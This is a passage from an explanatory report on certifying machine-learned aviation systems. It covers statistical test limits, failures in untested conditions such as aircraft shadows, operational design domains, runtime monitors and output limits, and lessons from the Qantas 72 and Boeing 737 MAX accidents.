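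The result holds only if the images are independent, if they were not used to choose the network, and if the aircraft will meet conditions like those in the test data. The first condition is easy to violate. Suppose the 100,000 images are frames from 500 landings, and the network tends to get all the frames from a landing right or all of them wrong. The test may then provide little more information than 500 independent images would, and the margin grows from 0.4 to about 6 percentage points.

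Halving the margin also takes four times as many images. If the network makes no mistakes, engineers can use the failure-free formula, with images in place of hours. A perfect score on 100,000 independent images gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in 33,000. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 33,000 in under an hour, so the test cannot rule out an error on every flight.

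### From images to flight hours

A system can combine several images before it acts, so an error on one image need not cause a failure. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through an example in which a system uses a network to detect "No Entry" signs while an airplane taxis, and warns the pilots about them. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missed warning is a minor failure, with a target rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this target among the possible causes and allows for two signs on an average flight of four hours, which makes the network's share 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

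The airplane taxis at up to 30 knots. It covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, so if the system must recognise a sign from 85 metres away, it has little more than a second to do so. It examines 12 images and reports a sign if the network detects one in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

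$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}m^i(1-m)^{12-i}$$

With m at 0.1, this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the target. Multiplying by two signs and dividing by four hours gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ missed signs per flight hour. So a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough. Pai calculates that m could rise to about 0.124 before the system exceeded the target, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the test set needs at least 26,393 independent images.

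But the 12 images are not independent. They show the same sign in the same light, about a tenth of a second apart, and a frozen network produces similar outputs for similar images. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. The table shows how this can affect a network whose overall miss rate is held at 10%.

| How the misses are distributed | Chance of missing a sign | Missed signs per flight hour |
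|---|---|---|
| Independently across images | 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| 1% of signs are hard, and the network misses them in 90% of images | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| The network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Target | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In the second case, the network has the same average error as in the first but misses 50 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and uses the independence assumption only to set requirements. Engineers have to verify those requirements with realistic sequences of images.

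They could also test whole encounters with signs. By the failure-free formula, 15,000 independent encounters without a miss would support the target with 95% confidence. That is about 7,500 flights, which is practical for a large airline. Pai's example leaves out false alarms and assumes the camera works properly, so a real project would need more evidence. Testing could plausibly provide much of it.

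The same method fails for the runway camera. If a flight lasts two hours and ends with one approach, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows two dangerous errors in a billion approaches. To show that the camera system meets this target, engineers would need 1.5 billion independent approaches without a dangerous error. According to Rushby and colleagues, the whole Airbus A320 family had made a little over 62 million flights by 2014.

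Correlation between tests can also make good results misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that in some cases a run with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than a run with a few. A plausible reason is that testers would also see a long run without failures if they kept repeating nearly the same easy test.

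### Examining AI like a pilot

Regulators license human pilots without calculating their failure rates. In 2020 Mark Roboff, who chaired SAE's committee on AI in aviation, suggested in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that AI be treated similarly. Examiners require a pilot to complete ground school and then a check ride, in which they watch the pilot fly, but they don't study the neurons in the pilot's brain. For a network, representative training data would replace ground school, and well-designed simulator tests would replace the check ride.

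A check ride is weak evidence by itself. If a candidate performs 30 manoeuvres without a serious mistake, the failure-free formula shows only that the candidate's error rate is probably below 10%. Examiners can accept such a small sample because they already know a lot about how people generalise. Someone who can land on three runways can usually land on a fourth, and will probably notice if the view ahead makes no sense. A network might pass the same test by recognising the hangars beside the runway. Engineers therefore most need to test whether the network can generalise, which examiners can assume of a human candidate.

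A network can be tested for much longer than a person can. A simulator can put it through 100,000 approaches, including many that would be too dangerous to fly. But pilots differ from one another, while every airplane in a fleet would carry the same network, so a runway that caused an error in one airplane could cause the same error in all of them.

Roboff's comparison does raise a fair question about the target. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. A network that takes over a pilot's task might also make flying safer, even if it fails far more often than once in a billion hours, and testing could show a more modest improvement much sooner. But current rules for aircraft equipment base the target on the harm a failure would cause, not on how well a person used to do the job.

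## Behaviour that appears only in untested conditions

A statistical bound on a network's error rate assumes that the aircraft will meet conditions like those in the test data. The main criticism of approving a learned model by testing is that this assumption can fail unnoticed. A model can pass every test drawn from its stated operational design domain (ODD) and still fail in a condition the ODD left out or described too coarsely.

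Let e be the error rate in testing, w the share of landings that take place in some untested condition, and e_u the error rate in that condition. The error rate in service is then

$$(1-w)\,e + w\,e_u$$

Suppose the runway camera gives a bad position on one test landing in 1,000, and no test image shows the airplane's own shadow across the runway markings. In service, such a shadow appears on 2% of landings, and the network fails on half of those. The error rate in service is then about 1.1%, or eleven times the measured rate. Engineers could measure the one in 1,000 rate more precisely with another million shadow-free test images, but they still wouldn't find the failures caused by shadows.

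### Three kinds of novelty

The simplest kind of untested condition is an input from outside the ODD. If only bare runways are allowed, a pilot or a monitor can check for snow and know that the airplane is outside the ODD. But the ODD may not mention smoke, in which case they have no limit to check when smoke from a grass fire drifts across the runway.

A rare combination inside the ODD is harder to spot. The glare from low sun, a wet runway and fresh paint together may be new even if each condition is familiar. An ODD with ten conditions at five levels each has almost 9.8 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests could cover all 1,125 pairs of levels from different conditions, but they could miss a failure that needs three or more conditions at once.

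Operating conditions can also change gradually after approval. Airports repaint markings, replace lamps and put up buildings, and camera lenses age. Each landing looks much like the one before, so people may not notice when a frozen model is being used outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. The ODD may not reveal the change, because a description such as "standard runway lighting" can still apply after the lamps change colour.

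### Unintended behaviour without a line of code

Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace served on the committee that developed DO-178C. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), he argues that engineers must show both that a safety-critical system works and that it has no unexpected behaviour.

In ordinary software, the DO-178C check for code that no test has run can expose unintended behaviour and give engineers specific code to examine. In *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer explains that a learned model's unintended behaviour may come from its training data instead. An input unlike any in training can activate a network's neurons in a new pattern and produce an unexpected, possibly dangerous output.

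Every input runs all of a network's code, so researchers have proposed measuring which neurons, or patterns of neurons, the tests activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of these measures, lists how they relate to the aims of testing as an open problem. Zheng and colleagues likewise think neural coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that the usual assurance activities cannot measure or prevent some of the unexpected behaviour that training introduces, so engineers cannot guarantee its absence.

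The FAA largely accepts this, writing in its roadmap that anomalous behaviour in a learned model "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It planned to finish cataloguing such behaviour by the end of 2025, and it wanted research into whether a designer can adequately describe the environment in which a system will operate. That question is awkward for the FAA because it has told manufacturers that a model's intended behaviour is its output inside the ODD. If designers cannot describe the environment well, they cannot say exactly which behaviour they intended.

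### Experiments with runway cameras

A NASA study gives an example of a neural network failing in ordinary conditions it was never trained for. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes tests of a system that steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and a simple controller then steers. The researchers ran two trained networks, supplied by the system's designers, in a flight simulator. Each trip down the runway took about three minutes.

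The designers had trained the network in the time-of-day test only on images from 9 a.m. Its performance was satisfactory in the morning and better around noon. It dropped after 2 p.m. because the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in view of the camera, and the system then "effectively stops working". He and Schumann counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet from the centreline. They graph the success rates but do not state the number of runs, so the study is better evidence that such a failure happens than of how large the drop is.

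The network might well have passed a test on 9 a.m. images that the designers had held back from training. The noon images also differed from the training images, but the network did better on them. A detector that flagged everything unlike the training data would therefore have raised false alarms at the time of day when the network performed best.

He and Schumann also simulated dirt by covering part of the image with a patch. One network performed very well overall but failed when the patch covered critical areas. The other was worse on average but less sensitive to dirt. An engineer choosing by average score would have picked the network with the more dangerous weakness.

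Cofer's team deliberately produced a similar failure by training a network on morning images and running it at 4 p.m. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes work on an experimental system from Boeing. Researchers searched simulated runway scenarios for failures, diagnosed them, and retrained the network.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning avionics. It describes a network for spotting other aircraft that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The network's training images included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. More pictures of R66s would probably not have revealed the mistake, and few people would think to list traffic cones among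 the conditions for an aircraft detector.

### Describing the domain better

The regulators' most direct reply is that these ODDs were poor. Cima and colleagues agree that an incomplete description of the operating conditions is one of the most common pitfalls in practical machine learning. They retell an old story about a tank detector that had learned to tell the time of day instead, because the pictures with and without tanks were taken at different hours. Requiring both kinds of picture at every hour would have exposed the problem. The centreline network's designers could likewise have exposed its problem by asking for afternoon images.

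This works when somebody can name the missing condition. EASA requires an operational design domain (ODD) but lets the applicant decide how to write one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes starting with three broad headings (scenery, environment and moving objects) and dividing them into increasingly specific attributes. It acknowledges that an ODD is complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing. A structured list makes omissions less likely, but engineers have no test to show that the list is complete.

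A team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried to avoid the problem by working backwards from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start with recorded conditions, each described by a set of numbers, and calculate how close any new condition x is to them. Let α_i(x) be the closeness to recorded condition i. It equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls toward 0 along a bell curve. The combined score is

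$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A single recorded condition one curve-width away gives a score of about 0.61, and six at that distance give more than 0.99. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold so that it should exclude no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, of new conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

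The method can follow an irregular boundary that an expert would find hard to write down. But Christensen and colleagues state that it finds where the data are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. The ODD therefore includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and leaves out safe ones that nobody recorded. The method is also limited to the quantities people chose to record. If the recordings for a runway camera included visibility and sun angle but not the position of the aircraft's shadow, the ODD would set no limit on the shadow's position.

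### Looking harder before approval

The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. Exhaustive testing is impractical even in simulation. With six conditions at ten levels each, running every combination for three minutes would take 5.7 years on one simulator.

After each test, He and Schumann's tool updates a statistical model that predicts how well the system will do in any combination of conditions. It then picks the next test where the prediction is most uncertain, or where success seems to turn into failure. This is a good way to look for rare combinations because it spends little time on conditions where the system clearly works. Cima and colleagues also recommend averaging the errors separately for different parts of the ODD, which would expose a weakness like the runway alignment network's at night.

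But He and Schumann found the shadow problem because they varied the time of day and their simulator drew shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon tests might have shown no problem. Newer simulators have the same limitation. One at DLR can vary daylight, rain, snow and fog, but even thorough testing across those conditions could miss a problem that appears only in smoke.

Mathematical proofs of robustness help even less with this sort of novelty. A shadow over much of the runway changes the image far more than a proof of local robustness allows for.

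### Checking the conditions in flight

If engineers cannot test every condition, the aircraft can try to detect when it has left the tested ones. Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* summarises certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be monitored during operation and checked against the training data.

Some conditions, such as the time of day, are easy to supervise. He and Schumann's monitor allows the centreline system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. But the time is only a proxy for the shadow, whose position also depends on the season and the direction of the runway. On an overcast day there may be no shadow. A rule derived from one runway could allow a dangerous morning landing on another, and it could stop the system unnecessarily on a cloudy afternoon. The monitor also allows half an hour of operation after performance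 has started to fall.

Software can also check the image itself, by measuring its brightness, contrast and amount of fine texture, and reject it if a value is out of range. Cima and colleagues point out that if the system brightens a dark picture before checking it, the picture passes, although it may contain less information than one taken in good light.

Detecting an unfamiliar scene is much harder. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the images a camera could actually capture are a small, irregular subset of the possible combinations. Detectors therefore usually compress the image to a short summary and check whether that looks normal. An abnormal summary is evidence of an abnormal image, but a normal one is weak evidence that the image is normal, because the compression may have discarded whatever was unusual. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute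 for a detector. Cima and colleagues report that modern networks' confidence often fails to match how often they are right, and that it is meaningful only for familiar data.

Christensen and colleagues measured error rates for methods that judge whether a condition is familiar, using data from a collision-avoidance system. The data describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so each condition was far simpler than a camera image. In one experiment, the researchers left a whole region out of the data and then checked how many points from that region each method wrongly accepted as familiar.

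| Method | Unfamiliar points wrongly accepted | Unfamiliar points detected |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Closeness score, with no examples from the missing region | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Closeness score, with examples marked as outside the ODD | 0.55% | 99.45% |

The middle row is the most relevant to untested conditions, since engineers have no examples of a condition that nobody thought of.

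The method did worse on false alarms. In a separate test with a million points, the team set the threshold to exclude 10% of conditions like the recorded ones. The method rejected 41% of the points inside the vertical component's ODD and 54% of those inside the horizontal component's. The recordings did not cover large parts of either domain. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on whether future flights resemble past ones, and the team did not evaluate how the method performs when operating conditions drift away from those recorded.

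Even a 10% false-alarm rate would be a problem for an airline. Suppose one landing in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar condition, and a runway-camera monitor detects 96% of these but also raises an alarm on 10% of the other landings. It would raise an alarm on about 101 landings in every 1,000, and about 100 of those alarms would be false. The manufacturer could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the unfamiliar conditions.

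Some dangerous changes also leave the data looking normal. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes unforeseen situations in which a system's underlying dynamics change without shifting the distribution of its data, and argues that detectors that look for such a shift are poorly suited to finding them. Similarly, if a camera's mounting slipped by half a degree, the pictures would still show ordinary runways, but the network could calculate the wrong distance from them.

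Despite these weaknesses, Cima and colleagues consider detecting out-of-distribution inputs essential to learning assurance, because the aircraft needs a way to check whether the statistical guarantee applies. They acknowledge that such a detector is itself a runtime safety monitor. The case for relying on evidence gathered before approval therefore depends partly on a monitor that operates in flight, and engineers need evidence about that monitor too.

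### Learning from service

The FAA expects the developer of a learned model to consider the conditions the model will meet throughout the product's life. An airliner may fly for decades, so the developer of an aircraft's runway camera would have to anticipate many changes in runway paint and lighting. For changes the developer did not foresee, the FAA relies on its normal monitoring of aircraft in service.

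This suits gradual change fairly well, provided that somebody measures the errors. An airline could record the camera's estimate on each landing and later compare it with an accurate satellite position. Suppose new markings at one airport double the share of landings with a large but harmless error, from 1% to 2%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 800 landings to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, or 40 days at 20 landings a day. The manufacturer could then remove the airport from the ODD while it retrained the network.

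Monitoring in service is much less effective against rare combinations. If a fleet makes 4,000 landings a day, a combination that arises once in a million landings will occur about once every 250 days. Smaller errors may not precede it, so the first report of the problem could follow an accident. That report would still help protect the rest of the fleet, which carries the same network, but regulators approve designs in advance largely to avoid learning about problems through accidents.

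### Whether output limits cope better

A limit on the aircraft's position does not depend on detecting unfamiliar conditions. In Cofer's demonstration, the badly trained network runs alongside three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One uses satellite navigation, another uses conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The system predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and commands it to slow down or halt if that point is too far from the centreline.

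When Cofer's team ran the morning-trained network in the afternoon, a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The monitor's rule doesn't refer to shadows, so the monitor would presumably have reacted the same way to dirt on the lens or a repainted line. This is an advantage over testing and over detectors for unfamiliar inputs, although Cofer's slides show individual runs and give no success rate. The design also includes a detector that judges whether the network's input resembles its training data. Cofer uses it to help decide when the network can resume after an intervention, which is a sensible use given that the detector is often wrong.

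The protection is weaker where the limit depends on the same camera. In Cofer's design, the satellite monitor calculates position by adding up velocity. Its error grows over time, so the system corrects it with the estimate from image processing. The inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the image-processing software mistook the edge of a shadow for a painted line, the error might therefore spread to all three monitors. Engineers would need to test for that specifically. Some of He and Schumann's checks have a similar weakness. One trips when the network's output jumps around, so it could miss an error if a shadow consistently fooled the network and the wrong output stayed smooth and plausible.

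Position limits also don't protect against some hazards. If a truck is standing on the centreline, an aircraft that follows the centreline perfectly will hit it. A monitor for that hazard has to recognise the truck, possibly in bad light or from an unusual angle, so it would face untested conditions of its own. Cima and colleagues note that recognising an unsafe condition is itself a sensing task when the hazard is a vehicle on the runway or other air traffic.

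Even a simple limit depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Cofer's monitors use a stored runway database and braking figures. On an icy runway, the aircraft would slide further than predicted, and the command to stop could come too late. Conventional software can also fail in unforeseen conditions, as it did in the 737 MAX crashes. But engineers can list the few measured quantities that the position limit depends on and add a margin for each, while they have no comparable list of everything that might appear in front of a camera.

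A limit can also make monitoring in service more useful. If the network begins to fail at an airport with new markings, the aircraft will stop or break off approaches there more often, and each event will give the manufacturer a record of a condition it had not tested. The airline would lose some service, but the manufacturer could learn about the problem before it caused an accident.

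## Whether output limits are more trustworthy than the model

A monitor that checks an aircraft's position can intervene when a network fails for a reason nobody foresaw. But engineers also have to design the monitor and the backup function, and either can fail. How reliable they are depends a lot on what the monitor has to measure and what it shares with the network.

### How a limit fails

Engineers may define the safe region wrongly. Suppose an airport closes the first 500 metres of a runway for repairs, but the stored chart still shows the full length. Even if the monitor's code were mathematically proven to enforce the safe region, it would allow a landing among the construction vehicles, because the region itself is wrong. Brat and Pai therefore want engineers to derive the monitor's specification from system requirements that experts have checked, and to take account of the safety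 analysis, but people can get these steps wrong too.

Even with the right limit, a monitor can miss a violation or notice it too late. Designers often make a monitor wait before it acts, so that a momentary sensor glitch does not trip it. An airplane moving sideways at three metres per second drifts six metres during a two-second wait. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more needless trips.

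If an output limit trips on an approach where nothing is wrong, the airline loses a landing and control passes to a backup that has some chance of failing. Brat and Pai recommend planning responses, such as a self-test, for false alarms and missed violations as well as for real alarms.

The network and the monitor may also fail together, most obviously if they share a camera. Other shared sources of error are harder to spot. For example, engineers might have labelled the training images using the same runway survey that the monitor uses in flight. If the survey places a runway 20 metres too far to the left, the network may have learned that error, and the monitor will not detect it.

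Lastly, the backup may take over an airplane that it can't save. For example, the network might weave from side to side in steeper and steeper turns while the monitor checks only whether the airplane is inside the corridor. By the time the airplane leaves the corridor, it could be low, slow and banked at 40 degrees, and a climb that would work from level flight may not work. Engineers could also limit bank and speed, but they would have to specify each extra limit, and each could trigger the backup needlessly.

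### Bank angles and runways

Bank angle is among the easiest quantities to limit on an aircraft. Inertial sensors measure it, engineers know roughly what angle is too steep, and the monitor compares the measured angle with the limit. A height limit takes more work because the monitor needs a terrain map and assumptions about the pull-up, but it still compares numbers that the aircraft can obtain without the network.

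No sensor measures whether the strip of tarmac ahead is the runway. A second network could check the first one's answer, but it would need the same kind of evidence and might make the same mistakes. The usual alternative is to check whether the airplane is in the right place according to the chart, which is easier. This works well for large errors. If a taxiway runs parallel to the runway 150 metres away, a satellite position accurate to within 10 metres will easily show if the airplane has lined up with the taxiway instead.

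Small errors are harder for the monitor to catch. On a runway 45 metres wide, the edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline. If the airplane's outer wheels are four metres from its own centreline, they reach the edge when the airplane is 18.5 metres off. If the measured position could be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor has to trip at a measured error of 8.5 metres to catch every such case. But an airplane exactly on the centreline could then appear to be 10 metres off, so the monitor would make the airplane abandon some perfect approaches.

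A better satellite receiver would solve this, but a manufacturer that could always locate the airplane to within a metre would have less need for the camera. The FAA raises the same issue when it asks why a trustworthy backup is not the primary system. Even an exact position would not show whether the airport has closed the runway.

### How good the monitor has to be

Suppose the network gives dangerous guidance at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Even if the backup always works, the monitor can miss at most one in 100,000 of these failures if the system is to meet the target for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. When the consequences are less severe, the target is looser and the monitor can miss many more.

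| Target per flight hour | Network failures the monitor may miss | Failures it must catch in a row, for 95% confidence | Flight hours for the network to fail that often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 1 in 10 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

The last column matches the hours needed to test a single component against each target. A manufacturer that waited for the network to fail naturally would therefore save no testing time by adding a monitor.

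Engineers don't have to wait for the network to fail to test the monitor, because they can feed it bad guidance on purpose. If each simulated approach takes three minutes, 300,000 of them would take 625 days on one simulator, or about a week on 100. This is an advantage of output limits, because engineers can simulate the result of a network failure without having discovered the failure itself.

Testing a healthy monitor with artificial errors leaves out whatever causes the real ones, so it can't reveal failures whose cause also affects the monitor. Suppose the network fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and 1% of those failures have a cause that also keeps the monitor from detecting them, such as an electrical fault or a bad survey. The system's failure rate then can't be lower than 10⁻⁶ per hour, even if the monitor catches every other failure.

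Needless trips add to the risk. If the monitor trips needlessly once every 1,000 hours on average, and the backup fails once in 100,000 uses, these trips alone add 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, ten times the target. Necessary trips add another 10⁻⁹.

To put these together, let λ be the rate at which the network fails dangerously, β the share of those failures that blind the monitor, and m the share of the rest that the monitor misses. Let f be the rate of needless trips and b the chance that the backup fails when used. If β and m are small, the accident rate is approximately

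$$\lambda(\beta + m) + (f + \lambda)\,b$$

The first row below uses the numbers already given, with m at one in 100,000. Each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Design | Accidents per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Monitor misses a tenth as many failures | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Network fails a tenth as often | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A tenth as many failures blind the monitor | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
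| No failures blind the monitor | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

When most failures come from causes shared by the network and the monitor, a more accurate monitor helps little, but a better network still helps. Even with no shared causes, the system misses the target by a factor of 12, mostly because the monitor trips when it doesn't need to.

The formula also implies that the network's reliability matters even when the monitor is perfect. If the network failed once every ten hours, the backup would have to take over that often. If the backup failed once in 100,000 uses, its failures would then cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

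### How much credit a monitor should earn

In practice, the main dispute is over how far a monitor may lower the network's required DAL. A lower level would save the manufacturer work on the component that is hardest to assure.

Peterson and colleagues argue for a large reduction. They consider advanced control software that adapts to conditions in flight, which engineers can't analyse fully in advance. In their air taxi plan, companies would first use the low-DAL software with highly trained pilots, and it would mature in service before less skilled pilots came to depend on it. This seems reasonable while the skilled pilots are on board, because they keep b small.

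Other positions vary a good deal:

| Text | What it allows for the monitored function |
|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21, the runtime assurance standard | It may lack traditional development assurance, but the monitor and backup need the level that the safety assessment sets |
| Brat and Pai | Its level may be lower than the monitor's, but the duty to assure it remains |
| UK military notice | A monitor might reduce the rigour it needs, but some development assurance remains necessary |
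| EASA policy, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it | No reduction simply because a learned component is part of a larger system |
| EASA's latest draft, as an unsigned essay describes it | Possibly one level lower if the AI makes operations safer overall, but not for the most catastrophic failures |

The arithmetic supports giving a monitor some credit when failures would be less severe. If a failure would be major, a monitor that reliably catches nine in ten dangerous outputs reduces risk about as much as a tenfold improvement in the network, and engineers could plausibly demonstrate that catch rate. If a failure would be catastrophic, the manufacturer can justify large credit only by showing that almost nothing could make the network and the monitor fail together. It would have to argue this mainly from the design, because tests are unlikely to reveal rare causes that affect both.

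The arithmetic also can't determine how many levels a monitor should take off the network's DAL, because a DAL is not a failure rate. Brat and Pai left it to later work to establish how their recommendations fit with ARP4754, the standard that guides the assignment of levels. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* also leaves open how to determine and adjust the criticality of a learned component. Manufacturers therefore have no agreed way to decide how much a better monitor reduces the work needed on the network.

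### Qantas flight 72

Two accident histories give some evidence about how trusted automatic functions fail in practice. Neither involved machine learning.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

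The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the movement to functions that protect the aircraft when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too high (*In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA*, 2011). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The protections can override the pilots, so they work much like an output limit.

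Three sensor units each supplied a value for the angle. About two minutes before the upset, one of them began sending false spikes labelled as valid data. In these spikes the reported angle jumped from about 2 degrees to more than 50.

Airbus had planned for a faulty unit. The flight control computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed too much from the middle of the three units' values, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if it stayed wrong for more than one second. But after the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next values without first comparing them.

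On this flight, one spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. Another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers averaged 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3, got about 26, and commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

The computers also monitored themselves, and after the first pitch-down, the one controlling the elevators handed control to another. But that computer used the same algorithm and received the same bad data. The aircraft pitched down again, less severely, within three minutes.

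Airbus had introduced the flaw before certification, in a redesign that fixed a problem found in flight tests. Its tests of the new version covered that problem but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The manufacturer of the sensor units had not identified this kind of failure either. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the algorithm handled every type of input in each mode, especially in the transitions between modes.

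The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous. It knew of one such event in 28 million flight hours, a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the target of 10⁻⁷. But a single event doesn't establish that the true rate met the target, because the method used for tests with one failure gives 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

This accident supports the concern that an output limit can itself create a hazard. The aircraft was flying normally, and a trusted protection in conventional software pushed its nose down because of bad data. A runway monitor that relied on a false satellite position could also intervene when nothing was wrong.

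The accident also weakens the case for certification and testing. Design reviews, safety analysis and testing all missed a flaw in an algorithm far simpler than most neural networks. If this can happen with traceable software, passing a similar process is weaker evidence that a neural network is safe.

The accident does not show that such protections do more harm than good. The ATSB did not try to count the stalls they had prevented, and the computers filtered out almost all of the false spikes on this flight. Limits on how far the protections could move the elevator also reduced the danger. One could add at most about 4 degrees of movement in those conditions, and the other 6. Neither would realistically have responded to such brief spikes within 500 feet of the ground. Airbus kept the protections and redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it, according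 to an ATSB safety issue notice (2011).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

False angle-of-attack data also contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, the false data came from a single sensor and activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

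Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, made the control column feel lighter in some unusual manoeuvres than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was an ordinary automatic function without adequate limits on what it could do.

The FAA's review of the redesigned airplane (2020) explains how MCAS went wrong. A single MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches, but releasing the switches reset the system. If the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After repeated commands, the pilots could no longer counter the stabiliser with the control column alone.

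Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by AirInsight, concluded that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and increased its maximum command to 2.5 degrees. It also concluded that the hazard analysis classed unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a major failure, so Boeing did not have to analyse it more rigorously. According to Bellamy (2019), Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement by trimming the stabiliser or cutting off its motor.

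The pilots were in effect the backup function. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, the same airplane had a similar fault, and its crew cut off the motor and completed the flight safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could cope, but the crews of the two accident flights faced several confusing warnings at once and could not. The FAA then required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure.

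The required software changes included several output limits and monitors:

- The computers compare the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. If these differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS can activate only once each time the measured angle becomes too high.
- It must stop before the stabiliser moves too far for the pilots to control the airplane with the column alone.
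- Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them after a total of one second of disagreement.

With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but can't always tell which sensor is wrong. Switching MCAS off is a reasonable response because the airplane needs it only in unusual manoeuvres. Switching off the runway camera is not as easy a solution, because an airplane close to the ground still has to land or climb away.

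The comparison between computers was harder to get right. During test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers had received slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software. To reduce needless trips of a related monitor, Boeing also made the standby computer use elevator commands from the computer it was checking. This made the two computers less independent, so Boeing added another monitor to check those commands.

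The FAA did not accept these limits in place of development evidence. It required traceable software requirements and new safety analyses. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests.

The cap on MCAS's authority is fair evidence for output limits. It preserves the pilots' control whatever causes the false reading, so engineers don't have to predict every way a sensor could fail. But someone first has to recognise that the function needs a cap. Boeing's hazard analysis had rated the failure as major, and a monitor designed from the same analysis might also have received too little rigour.

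For regulators, the 737 MAX crashes are evidence that certification can miss a dangerous function even when engineers can write exact requirements for it. They can point out that the remedy was better analysis as well as tighter limits. The crashes are weaker evidence about learned models, because MCAS responded to bad sensor data as its requirements specified, while a neural network can also fail when its sensors work correctly.

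## Collision avoidance as a test of both approaches

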